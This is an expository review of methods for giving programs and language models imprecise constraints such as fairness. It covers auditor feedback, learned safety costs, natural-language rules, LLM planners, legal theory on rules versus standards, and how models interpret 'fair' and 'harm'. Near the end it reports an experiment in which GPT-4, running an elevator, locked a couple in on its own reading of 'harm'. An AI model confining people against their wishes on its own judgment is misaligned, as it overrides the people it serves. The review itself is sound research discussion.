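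The bound on objections also requires the odd-looking condition that, in weeks without objections, the program is no more accurate than the fair policy it is compared with. Otherwise, its extra accuracy in those weeks could offset breaches in others. An earlier version of the proof mistakenly left out this condition. The researchers give reasons to expect it to hold, for instance when successive batches are similar.

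### When the auditors disagree

Suppose the city appoints three supervisors, whose unstated distances between the widow and the widower are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. If the pair's chances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the slack is 0.05, the first two supervisors object and the third does not. The panel then reports a breach if it decides by majority, but not if it has to be unanimous.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) shows that, for any given pair of applicants, one member's verdict is always the verdict of such a panel, whatever chances the program gives the two applicants. Under majority rule, this is the member with the middle distance. If objections must be unanimous, it is the most lenient member, and if one objection is enough, it is the strictest. The same holds for every monotone rule, meaning one under which an additional objection can never cancel a report. (A rule that always or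 never reports counts as having an imaginary auditor.) The deciding auditor may differ between pairs, so guarantees for a single auditor who may change from case to case extend to panels.

This does not resolve the supervisors' disagreements. The council decides whose opinion counts when it picks the voting rule, before anyone knows which pairs will come up.

A panel also has to do more work. An auditor with a veto can stop after naming one pair, but panel members must go through all the pairs, 36 in a batch of nine. If each member named only one, three supervisors who all object to the widow's case might each name a different pair, and no pair would get a second vote.

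The 2024 method also replaces the fixed number of copies with a weight on fairness that adjusts as objections come in. Among computationally efficient methods, this slows the growth of both bounds from T^(7/9) to T^(2/3). Bechavod then considers a harder and more realistic situation, in which a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In that case, the bounds grow as T^(7/9) again. The city would face a similar problem, since it would learn little about the needs of people it turned away.

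### Learning a limit from comparisons

One can also ask people to compare cases, rather than wait for them to object. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses questions about three people at a time, such as whether the widow is more like the widower or a man recovering from a stroke, to learn a measure of distance between people. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use comparisons to learn a limit on behaviour. Their main example is a robot that must reach a target without hitting things, when nobody has specified how bad each collision is or how much is too much.

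A judge looks at two runs, says which is preferable, and labels each one safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every run has a hidden cost and that the judge usually prefers the cheaper one:

P(judge prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

If the costs are equal, the probability is one half. If run 1 costs 1 and run 2 costs 3, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until the formula fits the judge's answers. It treats each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose cost is set to zero.

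Comparisons show which of two runs is worse but reveal little about how much worse, and this matters when the constraint limits the average cost. Suppose the true limit is 5, nine runs cost 2 each, and in the tenth the robot hits an obstacle, gets stuck among others and runs up a cost of 60. The average is 7.8, which is over the limit. A learned model with a limit of zero might give the nine runs a cost of −1 each and the tenth a cost of 4. It gets every comparison and every label right, but its average is −0.5, so the robot doesn't change its behaviour. According to Li, Ruan and Geng, this happens regularly, because accidents lead to further accidents and true costs have a long tail of disasters, while the standard model tends to learn a symmetrical distribution.

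Their remedy is a "dead zone", which means that training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above a mark such as 1, instead of just above zero. In the example, the average turns positive once the tenth run's cost passes 9. They also add a term that rewards the model for spreading its costs out, which gives the robot a clearer signal to learn from. They prove that the dead zone always raises the learned cost of unsafe runs, which is the right direction, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the increase is the right size.

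They tried the method on six simulated robot tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles. The table gives the average true cost over five training runs:

| Task | Limit | Standard Bradley-Terry | New method | Trained on the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
| Walker2d (speed) | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5.03 |
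| Goal (obstacles) | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push (obstacles) | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button (obstacles) | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on five tasks and the new method on none. Robots trained with the new method usually earned a little less reward, and about a fifth less on the pushing task. In two driving simulations with a limit of 0.1, the new method stayed under it, at 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model went over. A small language model trained with the new method had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, as judged by another language model, against 76.5% for the standard approach.

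These are good results, but only the language task used preferences from people. For the robots and cars, a computer produced the preferences and labels from the exact cost formula, which the researchers hid from the learner. These tests therefore show that the method can recover a formula that exists, which is an easier problem than the city's. The researchers could also see that a dead zone of 1 worked better than 0.1 or 2 because they had the true costs. The method does adjust the dead zone during later training, using only the share of runs labelled unsafe, but it still assumes that the labels contain no mistakes or inconsistencies.

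### What the cases have to show

Whether the auditor must be consistent depends on the method. Gillen and colleagues assume that she always measures the difference between two people in the same way. Bechavod and colleagues allow her measure to change every week, but they compare their method only with policies that satisfy every week's auditor. If the auditor cares mostly about age in January and income in June, few policies will satisfy her both times. In the extreme case, only policies that give everyone the same chance remain, and a method could match their accuracy and still predict poorly.

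The auditor also has to be able to see a breach. In all these auditor models, fairness applies only within a batch, so nobody compares the widow who applies in March with the widower who applies in April. Gillen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule across batches would tie the program to decisions it made before it had learned anything. They show that no program could then limit both its breaches and its losses. The auditor also sees only what is on the form. If it does not show that a man cannot get out of bed alone, his file looks like his neighbour's, and she has no reason to object when the program treats them the same. Even if she knew, she could not object, because the model only lets her report that two people's treatment differs too much.

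*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2021) avoids some of this by having the auditor compare each decision with the one she would have made. She can then object to a single case, including one where the program gives a bedridden man too little. If the program's decisions are always within 0.05 of hers, and her own decisions about similar people never differ by more than 0.1, then the program's decisions about similar people never differ by more than 0.2. However, a program that closely copies a prejudiced auditor will pass her inspection. Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge this and propose estimating auditors' biases before trusting their judgments. They also note that auditors disagree about fairness even after rigorous training.

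Even a consistent auditor with complete files judges only the cases she is shown. For what the program learns from her judgments to hold for new applicants, Bechavod and colleagues have to assume that old and new applicants are drawn independently from the same unchanging population. The average of the program's successive policies is then approximately fair to nearly all pairs of applicants, but halving the remaining error takes about 16 times as many batches. Real populations also change, as people adapt their applications to what they think the program rewards and recessions change who can repay a loan. Amsterdam's correction also looked fine on old applications, but the bias reversed on new ones.

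### A formula nobody wrote

All these methods still produce a formula. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses texts labelled safe or unsafe to derive a set of linear inequalities on the numbers inside a language model. A text counts as safe if it satisfies all of them, and some of the inequalities respond to particular kinds of harm. A computer applies these learned inequalities as strictly as it would apply handwritten ones. In the robot tests, the formula is a small neural network that computes a cost. "Metric-free" learning has no separate formula for fairness, but the program still calculates every applicant's chance of approval. Its proofs also assume that the auditor has an exact distance in mind for every pair of applicants, so they don't cover an auditor who is undecided.

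This may still be worthwhile for the council. It does not have to choose between equal shares and shares by need before seeing any cases, and it gets a formula that a computer can optimise and an inspector can rerun. But agreement with past verdicts is weak evidence that the formula is right. On the button task, the standard cost model was 82% accurate and the new one 80%, yet the robot using the standard model exceeded the limit by 27%.

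The formula is also harder to challenge than one the council has published, because the bedridden man's daughter has no rule to quote. If she complains and the supervisor agrees with her, the remedy is to add 500 invented records to the training data, and neither woman can predict whose chances this will change.

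## Can a constraint be imposed by stating it in plain words?

The council already has a sentence, "be fair and respect families' wishes about timing", which the bedridden man's daughter can quote back to officials. The city could give the program that sentence instead of collecting a supervisor's objections. Software can translate it into a formula before any scheduling starts, such as a reward for good schedules, a penalty for bad ones or a logical test. Officials can inspect the translation before anyone uses it, but the program then follows the translation rather than the sentence. Alternatively, a language model can read the original sentence each time it draws up a schedule. This keeps the council's wording, but nobody can see in advance how the model will interpret it.

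### Sentences with a formula behind them

Work on turning sentences into numerical constraints goes back to HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020). Yang, Hu and colleagues believed it was the first of its kind. In the simpler version, a program moves around a 13-by-13 grid to collect a ball, a box and a key while obeying a sentence about lava, water or grass. Some sentences limit the number of visits (at most five steps on lava), some set a minimum distance (stay more than two steps from water), and some depend on what happened earlier (no water after grass).

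One neural network takes the sentence and the nearby squares as input. It produces a map of the forbidden squares and a limit on how often the program may enter them. A second network uses both to choose the next move. During training, the program receives a penalty for each breach, and so learns what the sentences mean. Yang and colleagues then tested it with new sentences, new rewards and no penalties. The program earned up to 11 times as much reward as earlier methods and cut breaches by a factor of up to 1.8, though they considered the problem far from solved.

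HazardWorld's constraints are written in plain words, but they are precise. Crowd workers wrote the 3,365 sentences to describe rules that the researchers had given them, including the exact number of visits or the exact distance. Each sentence therefore has one correct cost function, and a program that enters the lava a sixth time when the limit is five has clearly broken the rule. None of the sentences contained a vague instruction such as to keep "a sensible distance" from the water. The first network would have produced a map and a number for that instruction too, choosing one precise reading without indicating that there were others.

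Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, replaced the first network with language models already trained on large collections of text. A GPT model shortens the constraint and removes ambiguity. Other software uses templates to describe the current situation in words. A second language model, BERT, turns both texts into lists of numbers. If the lists are similar enough, the program counts a breach, so nobody has to supply the true cost function.

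Stating constraints in plain words makes them easier to write, but the writer may not notice two choices that affect how an imprecise constraint is applied. The GPT model's shortened version of the sentence fixes its meaning, and the researchers' similarity threshold fixes its boundary. The method also works better for bans than for wishes. "Stay off the lava" resembles a description of someone standing on lava, so similarity is a reasonable sign of a breach. But "visit around nine" resembles a report that the helper came around nine, so the method would count a punctual visit as a breach unless the GPT model first rewrote the wish as a ban.

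*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a similar translation for language models, with "Do not reveal private data" as an example. Unlike "lava" on a grid, "private" has borderline cases, and whoever or whatever produces the cost function also decides them.

A program may fail to match even a clear description to what is happening. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. Pictures that matched descriptions of good driving earned a bonus. Pictures that matched descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, were supposed to make the program weigh collisions more heavily. The share of catastrophic drives, those with more than four times the permitted cost, fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in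 the hardest setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

The descriptions of danger seem to have contributed little to either result. On a simulated racetrack, the descriptions' scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, and they had almost no effect on how heavily the program weighed collisions. Cars that barely drove may also explain some of the improvement in the hardest setting, where 28.6% of drives had no collisions or other penalties but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% under the standard method.

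### From a request to reward code

Allocating help to pregnant women is closer to the city's problem. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends women automated voice messages about health. Many stop listening, so its staff also phone some of them, but there are far more women than staff. A program already chooses whom to phone so that as many women as possible keep listening. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to let health experts change the program's priorities by typing a sentence.

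Suppose an expert asks the program to "slightly focus on the oldest" while still giving priority to everyone. Google's Gemini Pro model receives the request and a list of the facts recorded about each woman, such as her age group, income and education. It writes a line of code that awards points for each woman who is listening. Other software trains a calling policy to earn as many points as possible, tests it on simulated women, and reports how much of the listening came from each group. The model compares the reports, picks the draft that best fits the request, and bases new drafts on it. In one run, it first wrote a draft that favoured the three oldest age groups and another that favoured only two. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.17% of the listening under the first and 31.65% under the second, and the model chose the second.

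The researchers tested 16 such requests. For each, they wrote a formula for what it meant and hid it from the model. They scored the policies on a scale where phoning women at random was 0 and a policy trained on the hidden formula was 1. ARMMAN's fixed goal, which treats everyone equally, averaged 0.57. The model's first attempts averaged 0.87, and its revised ones averaged 0.93.

These scores show that the model usually directs the calls towards the women the request is about. They are much weaker evidence that it interprets "slightly" correctly. The researchers' formula gives 0.1 points for any woman who is listening and 2 more if she belongs to the oldest group, so an older listener counts 21 times as much as a younger one. In one of its revised drafts, the model made her count only 1.2 times as much, which is surely closer to what most people mean by "slightly". But the test treats 21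 to 1 as correct, so a policy that favoured older women only slightly could lose points. The researchers used the same two numbers for all 16 requests, and the sample prompt they publish contains a worked example with those numbers, which the model could copy.

In one request, the researchers asked the model to infer which women had technical difficulties in reaching a phone. They took this to mean women whose phone belongs to a husband or another relative. One of the model's first drafts also counted women who cannot read and women who want calls in the evening. Another draft, after revision, counted only women whose phone was their husband's and who had registered through certain organisations. On average, only about 6% of the facts used in the revised drafts were ones the researchers had used, yet the resulting policies scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have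 found facts that correlate with the right ones. The researchers' reading is also not obviously right, since a woman who cannot read may well have trouble with a phone.

They conclude that people may have to clarify ambiguous requests, and that health experts should watch how the benefits are distributed across groups. An advantage of translating a request before deciding is that people can check the translation first. If the city used such a system, the council could see that "fair" had become "a bedridden person counts three times" before any helper set out. But all of these results come from simulations, and ARMMAN has not used the system to decide whom to phone.

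### Rules for a checker, wishes for a judge

*U-Define*, the planning tool of Lee and colleagues, combines the two approaches: it translates hard constraints and leaves soft ones in words. In an earlier version, people used a slider to set how strictly the tool should enforce each constraint. Users did not know which number to choose or what difference it would make, so the researchers replaced the slider with two labels, hard and soft. The nurse's manager would have had similar trouble saying how many hours of pay a slight preference is worth.

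A parent planning a trip to Venice might enter "children wear flotation devices in the water" as a hard rule and "keep a relaxing pace" as a soft one. One language model turns the hard rule into a formula about the order and timing of events, then back into plain words so that the parent can confirm it. A second model drafts three plans, and a third translates them into a form that a model checker can search for breaches. A judge gives each plan one to five stars for the soft wishes and explains the rating, but the tool ranks the plans only by how many hard rules they break.

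Lee and colleagues had 12 people plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner with four versions of the tool. People found the full version more useful and satisfying than the versions with only hard constraints or no constraints. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the full version and the one with only soft constraints, though they needed fewer corrections with the full version. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured what people thought of the plans, not whether the plans met the constraints.

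Five participants changed a wish from soft to hard after the planner had ignored it, so the label came to reflect their distrust of the planner as well as how much they cared about the wish. Several dismissed the judge's explanations as opinions, and one asked how a plan that broke hard rules could get five stars. The judge rates only the soft wishes, so the stars may have been right, but they looked like a rating of the whole plan.

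Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an interior designer, tried the tool on their own work. They relied mostly on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, such as a budget of $3,500, were exact but did not fit a logic designed for the order of events. The tool misinterpreted others. For example, a university administrator wrote "one year" to mean the nine months of an academic year, but the tool interpreted it as twelve months.

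The researchers report 83.12% accuracy for translating rules and 97.4% for translating plans, based on 36 rules and three plans. Both figures measure how closely the text of a translation resembles one written by the first author, not how often the translation is right. For example, the formula G(¬swim_alone) means that a child never swims alone. Dropping the negation sign changes only one of the formula's 14 characters, but the formula then means that the child always swims alone. The measure also penalises harmless differences in the names of actions.

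Some of the errors did change the meaning. One rule required that the cook get a snack during the cooking. The translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a plan that served it after dinner would pass. The parent in Venice has a chance to catch such a mistake when the tool shows the rule in plain words again. Nobody tested the judge in this way, so the study does not tell us whether a plan with five stars really has a more relaxing pace than one with three. (How far one can rely on LLM judges in general is a separate matter.)

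### Leaving the words to the model

A language model that reads the constraint each time avoids translation errors, but it has to interpret the words correctly, keep track of them and find a plan that satisfies them. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to two standard puzzles, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One sentence said that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tried, the share fell by around 30%.

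The experiment also compared having the models write a plan themselves with having them translate the puzzle and the constraint into a formal language, from which ordinary software worked out a plan. Overall, the models did better when they wrote the plan themselves. Without the constraint, translation held up better when the puzzles had 50 blocks or when the researchers replaced familiar words with nonsense, but adding the constraint removed most of this advantage. A translation is easier to inspect, but these tests give no reason to think it is more often right.

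Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, increased the number of constraints. OpenAI's o3 found the shortest valid plan for 76% of block puzzles with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. However, the software that generated the constraints chose them to make the puzzles harder. In one puzzle, a program can reach a red ball in another room in four actions, but needs 14 if a green door must stay locked and a purple box must end up in a particular room. Some models left out the box, which violated the constraint. Others tried to pick up an object they were not facing, an error in tracking the world that has little to do with the wording.

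Newer models have overtaken the ones in these two studies, so the percentages are out of date. Both studies also tested only precise constraints. Huang and colleagues leave ambiguous ones to future work, and *LEXICON* builds its constraints from templates that each have an exact formula. *CCTU* (2026), a set of 200 tasks in which models use software tools, also checks every constraint by running code.

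A model can also understand a constraint at first and later stop following it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across 4,416 trials with models from seven companies, bans became less effective as the conversation grew longer, while instructions to do something remained effective. If the same is true of scheduling, a model would be more likely to stop following a ban on leaving frail people without help than an instruction to phone families about changes, although the ban matters more.

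### Wishes without an exact test

People seldom say which of their wishes are hard constraints and which are soft, so a model has to infer this from the wording. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *First Things First*, tested this with more than 3,500 screenshots from shopping, booking and ride-hailing apps, each paired with a request in everyday language. One person needed a room for four with a king-size bed, and ideally a balcony. No room met both requirements, but the model still recommended one with two double beds and a balcony. Another person preferred a hotel with a rating of at least 8.5. The model treated this preference as essential and replied that no room was suitable, although several met the actual requirements.

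The models did much better when the researchers told them which requirements were essential. This supports the two labels in *U-Define*, and suggests that the city should ask families whether a wish about timing is firm rather than let a model guess. But a room either meets or fails each requirement in the test, so although the test shows whether models recognise how much a requirement matters, it doesn't show whether they can tell what an imprecise requirement means.

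Tests that include less exact wishes need some way to score them. *TREK* (2026), a test of travel planning, uses fixed rules instead of LLM judges, even for needs that the traveller never states. But somebody first had to write those rules, and a model that interprets the needs differently loses points. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) reveals constraints on household tasks one at a time and uses LLM judges to check the plans. The models often began with a plausible plan but struggled to revise it as constraints accumulated, especially when the constraints came from the user rather than from the physical situation. The paper acknowledges that the judges may be biased.

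*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on the same plans, which makes it the most useful of these tests for imprecise constraints. It gave 18 models a total of 570 requests from travellers with different budgets, interests and tolerance for walking. Fixed rules check whether a plan is feasible, meets the explicit requirements, and suits preferences such as a slow pace. Four language models from different families then go through the plan activity by activity in the role of the traveller, and rate things like tiredness and time pressure from 1 to 5. The score is the median of the four.

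The models tended to produce plans that were feasible but exhausting. A home-help program could fail in the same way if it started every visit within 30 minutes of the requested time but sent a family a different helper each morning. People reviewed the judges' reasoning in 50 of the cases, covering 1,825 activities, which gives some protection against arbitrary ratings. But when a plan passes the rules for pace and the judges still rate it as tiring, either the rules are too lax or the judges are too strict, and nobody can ask the travellers because they are invented.

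## Who decides what the words mean?

Anyone who applies an imprecise constraint supplies part of its meaning. When a supervisor rules that a 9:40 visit was not "around nine", she settles something the council left open. A language model that interprets the council's sentence does the same. Courts already use models for some of this work. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an American federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though it did not decide the case.

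### Paying before or paying after

Economists of law treat the question of who decides what the words mean partly as a question of timing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might ban releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide later which substances those are.

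The rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the substances first. The standard costs more to use, because companies have to guess what a court will decide, and the court has to investigate each case. People also tend to comply better with rules, since they can find out cheaply what a rule requires. A rule has to be written only once but brings savings with every use, so Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, recommends rules for frequent activities, such as the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, and standards for situations that may never recur.

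Suppose a city wants to decide how long a frail person may safely go without help. Doctors could draw up a table of maximum gaps for $20,000, and a clerk could check each person's schedule against it for $1. Keeping the words "dangerously long" would cost only $2,000 in meetings, but a supervisor would have to read each person's file, at $10 a time. The table costs $18,000 more to write and saves $9 per decision, so it pays for itself after 2,000 decisions, or 20 weeks at 100 decisions a week. If a language model could read each file for two cents and a script could check the table for one cent, the table would save only one cent per decision. It would then take 1.8 million decisions, or about 346 years at the same rate, to pay for itself.

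Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expected machines to end the trade-off between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, a machine would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, and each citizen would receive the command that fits the situation. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the more modest claim that standards become less uncertain as computers get better at predicting how courts will apply them.

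Both arguments are about the cost of applying words, but the $20,000 paid for the doctors' knowledge of how long a person with diabetes or a pressure sore can wait. A two-cent reading does not include a new medical study, so its quality depends on the information already in the model and in the file. Kaplow makes a similar point about human judges. They would need unlimited time to take every circumstance into account, as people assume they do under a standard. In practice, a tax code is far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with.

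*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concludes that models show some genuine conceptual competence when judging whether someone has broken a rule, and that simple memorisation does not explain the results well. So the two-cent reading may be quite good. Whether it is as good as the doctors' table is a medical question, which the low price does not help answer.

When applying the council's sentence takes little effort, that can also change whether it works as a rule or a standard. Kaplow's distinction between the two depends on what people can know in advance rather than on the wording. If everyone knows that courts will follow a certain government study, a vague ban on hazardous substances works almost like a list. Similarly, if a model always gives the same verdict on the same facts, and families can put their own case to it beforehand, "dangerously long" works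 almost like a rule. If only the city can consult the model, families still have to guess, even though the verdict is just as fixed.

Kaplow's analysis is mainly about people deciding how to behave, and he notes that it needs changing for decisions about benefits. A bedridden man does not need to know the city's standard to comply with it, but his daughter can't argue that the city got his case wrong unless she can find out which meaning of "fair" the program used.

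### What models take "fair" to mean

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide a few items among a few people. They took ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human subjects and gave each problem to each model 100 times.

Their small example shows why "fairest" is not a sufficient instruction. In home-help terms, the city has three visits, on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, to divide between two households. Household A values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and household B at 35, 40 and 25.

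| A gets | B gets | Value to A, B | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Monday | 35, 35 | Both households are equally satisfied. |
| Monday | Wednesday | 45, 40 | Neither would rather have the other's visit. |
| Monday | Wednesday, Friday | 45, 65 | The worse-off household does as well as it can. |
| Monday, Friday | Wednesday | 80, 40 | The total is as high as possible. |

Economists call an allocation equitable if everyone is equally satisfied, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The envy-free schedule in the table leaves the Friday visit unused because any way of handing out all three visits would leave one household preferring the other's share.

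People in the 2007 experiment leaned towards equal satisfaction, while the models leaned towards envy-freeness or efficiency. Equal satisfaction was the most common choice among people in one problem, at 32.6%. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

Another problem added five units of money. Three people could receive items worth 45, 40 and 45 points to them, and giving all the money to the second person would bring everyone to 45. Of the human subjects, 55.1% proposed this, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models. The solution's flaw is that the third person would rather have the first person's item, which they value at 50.

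The models' preferences also depended on the form of the task. When Hosseini and Khanna listed several allocations and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o chose the equal one in more than 60% of its answers on each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini and Llama hardly ever did. A city would therefore have got a different meaning of "fair" from GPT-4o if it had asked the model to choose among finished schedules instead of drafting one.

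The models' explanations suggest why. They tended to give items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which often produces an envy-free or efficient result but rarely an equal one. They also made errors comparing numbers. So a draft may have reflected an easy procedure more than any view about fairness. Telling the models which meaning of fairness to use did not reliably fix this. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it about 17% of the time and the other models almost never did.

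Those models are now old, and better arithmetic might have removed the difference. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra, on a task that needs less calculation, in which the model receives a share and says whether it is acceptable. It compared each model's answers with those of 150 people, who each answered ten questions about four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73. Economists call your share proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total.

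Models were stricter than people about which shares they accepted. Among shares that were proportional or met a somewhat weaker guarantee, people who saw only their own share accepted 80%, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When everyone's share was visible, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra 19%. Most models readily accepted an envy-free share. When a share met only a weaker guarantee, people accepted it about half the time, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did. Overall, the models gave the same answer as the matched person in 55% to 67% of cases, and the newer and larger models agreed with people no more often than the small ones.

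People and models also traded differently. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

Han and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of three models to see which criterion each had used. Another language model classified the reasoning, and a second classifier largely agreed with it. Unless the allocation was envy-free, the wording of the question affected the choice of criterion more than the allocation did. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the three models usually compared it with a quarter of the total or with the other shares, but when asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only what they would gain. The researchers advise designers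 to treat the wording of the question as part of the system's design and to have the model report which criterion it applied.

A city that adopts a strict idea of fairness can harm people too. A program that required envy-freeness would cancel the Friday visit in the table, although either household would be glad of it. Han and colleagues object more generally that when items can't be split, a perfectly fair division often does not exist, and a model that requires one may reject arrangements that the people concerned would have accepted.

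We can't tell from either experiment what a model would do for the bedridden man, because neither included need. The human answers in the pirate study also came mostly from the United States and Canada. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a discouraging finding by Wang and others that models asked to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups, even where those differences would matter under a plausible idea of fairness. A home-help program that did the same would drift towards equal shares, even though nobody had chosen them.

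### Ambiguity collapse

Ambiguity collapse, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues define it, occurs when a model is given a word with several legitimate meanings and bases its answer on one of them, so that the people who would otherwise have discussed the meaning never do. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant gets a name, and may not notice that "qualified" could have meant productive, good at leading or able to work well with the team.

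Borderline cases can disappear in the same way. In the Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to look for books with "sex acts", the Bible is an obvious borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides that doubt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that users may need a short explanation of why such a case could go either way.

Human officials also pick one meaning, often without telling anyone. The researchers give three reasons to think models are different. First, models are cheap to use and always available, so one habit of interpretation affects a huge number of decisions. Second, people may weigh a colleague's opinion but accept a model's confident prose as the answer. Third, institutions usually settle meanings through a known procedure, in which a named person gives reasons and can be challenged.

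The point about scale is convincing, although badly worded questions on printed government forms have long had the same effect. The point about confident prose is a psychological claim, which the researchers qualify with "perhaps". The point about procedure seems the most important, and the city can do something about it. It could name an official responsible for how the program interprets "fair", publish that interpretation and hear complaints about it.

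Models should be compared with real officials, not ideal ones. The law school's article reports experiments that the legal scholar Eric Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. In a war crimes case, human judges were influenced somewhat by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but the AI models were not influenced at all. On a complicated question about which state's law applied, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models followed the rules every time. Posner also noted that the reasons judges publish are often not the reasons they had. Still, he would leave evenly balanced cases to a person, even one who in effect tosses a coin, because others can then dispute the result. This is close to the argument about procedure, and it doesn't assume that the person's answer is better.

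Somebody still has to choose what the words mean. A helper can arrive at only one time, and a program that answered every request by discussing the meanings of "fair" would leave people without help washing and dressing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to settle on one interpretation to be useful. They consider this a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe.

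One of those harms concerns agreements that depend on vague words. Diplomats write open-ended clauses so that states with different interests can sign, and the councillors may have voted for "be fair" because each had a different meaning in mind. A program that makes the word exact can break up such a majority. Jacobs and Wallach might welcome that, because they want people to argue openly about the values behind fairness formulas. But if the program's schedules follow one side's meaning and nobody tells the councillors, they lose their compromise without having that argument.

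### Borrowing from the courts

Courts have had to interpret imprecise words for centuries, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests some of their methods on language models. It opens with an experiment in which GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model locked them in. Later it interpreted "harm" differently under the same law and let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

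AI developers use written principles of this kind to train models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles picked at random from a list. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and training favours the chosen answers.

The original list contained both prohibitions and appeals to judgement. One principle prohibited choosing answers that are toxic, racist or sexist, or that encourage illegal or violent behaviour. Another called for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Someone still has to interpret the prohibition, though it is worded as a hard constraint, because "toxic" is no more exact than "dangerously long". The prohibition also becomes a matter of degree when the model compares pairs of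 answers, because if both are somewhat toxic, the model can only choose the less toxic one.

He and colleagues took 56 principles from the list that Anthropic published in 2023, which the company has since replaced, and turned each into a rule about a single answer. They then looked for ways to make different interpreters agree on whether an answer complies. (Five models asked about the rule on equality and fair treatment were unanimous in fewer than 15% of conversations.)

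They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With 12 interpreters, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six.

One remedy is to rewrite unclear rules, as legislatures and agencies do with unclear laws. The researchers had one model judge conversations in 12 ways, each based on a method lawyers use to read statutes. Another model proposed new wordings for a rule, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement on a set of difficult cases. In a second version, they trained the rewriting model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text. They tested the results on 5,000 real chatbot conversations not used for the rewriting.

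| Original rule for an answer | Disagreement | New rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |
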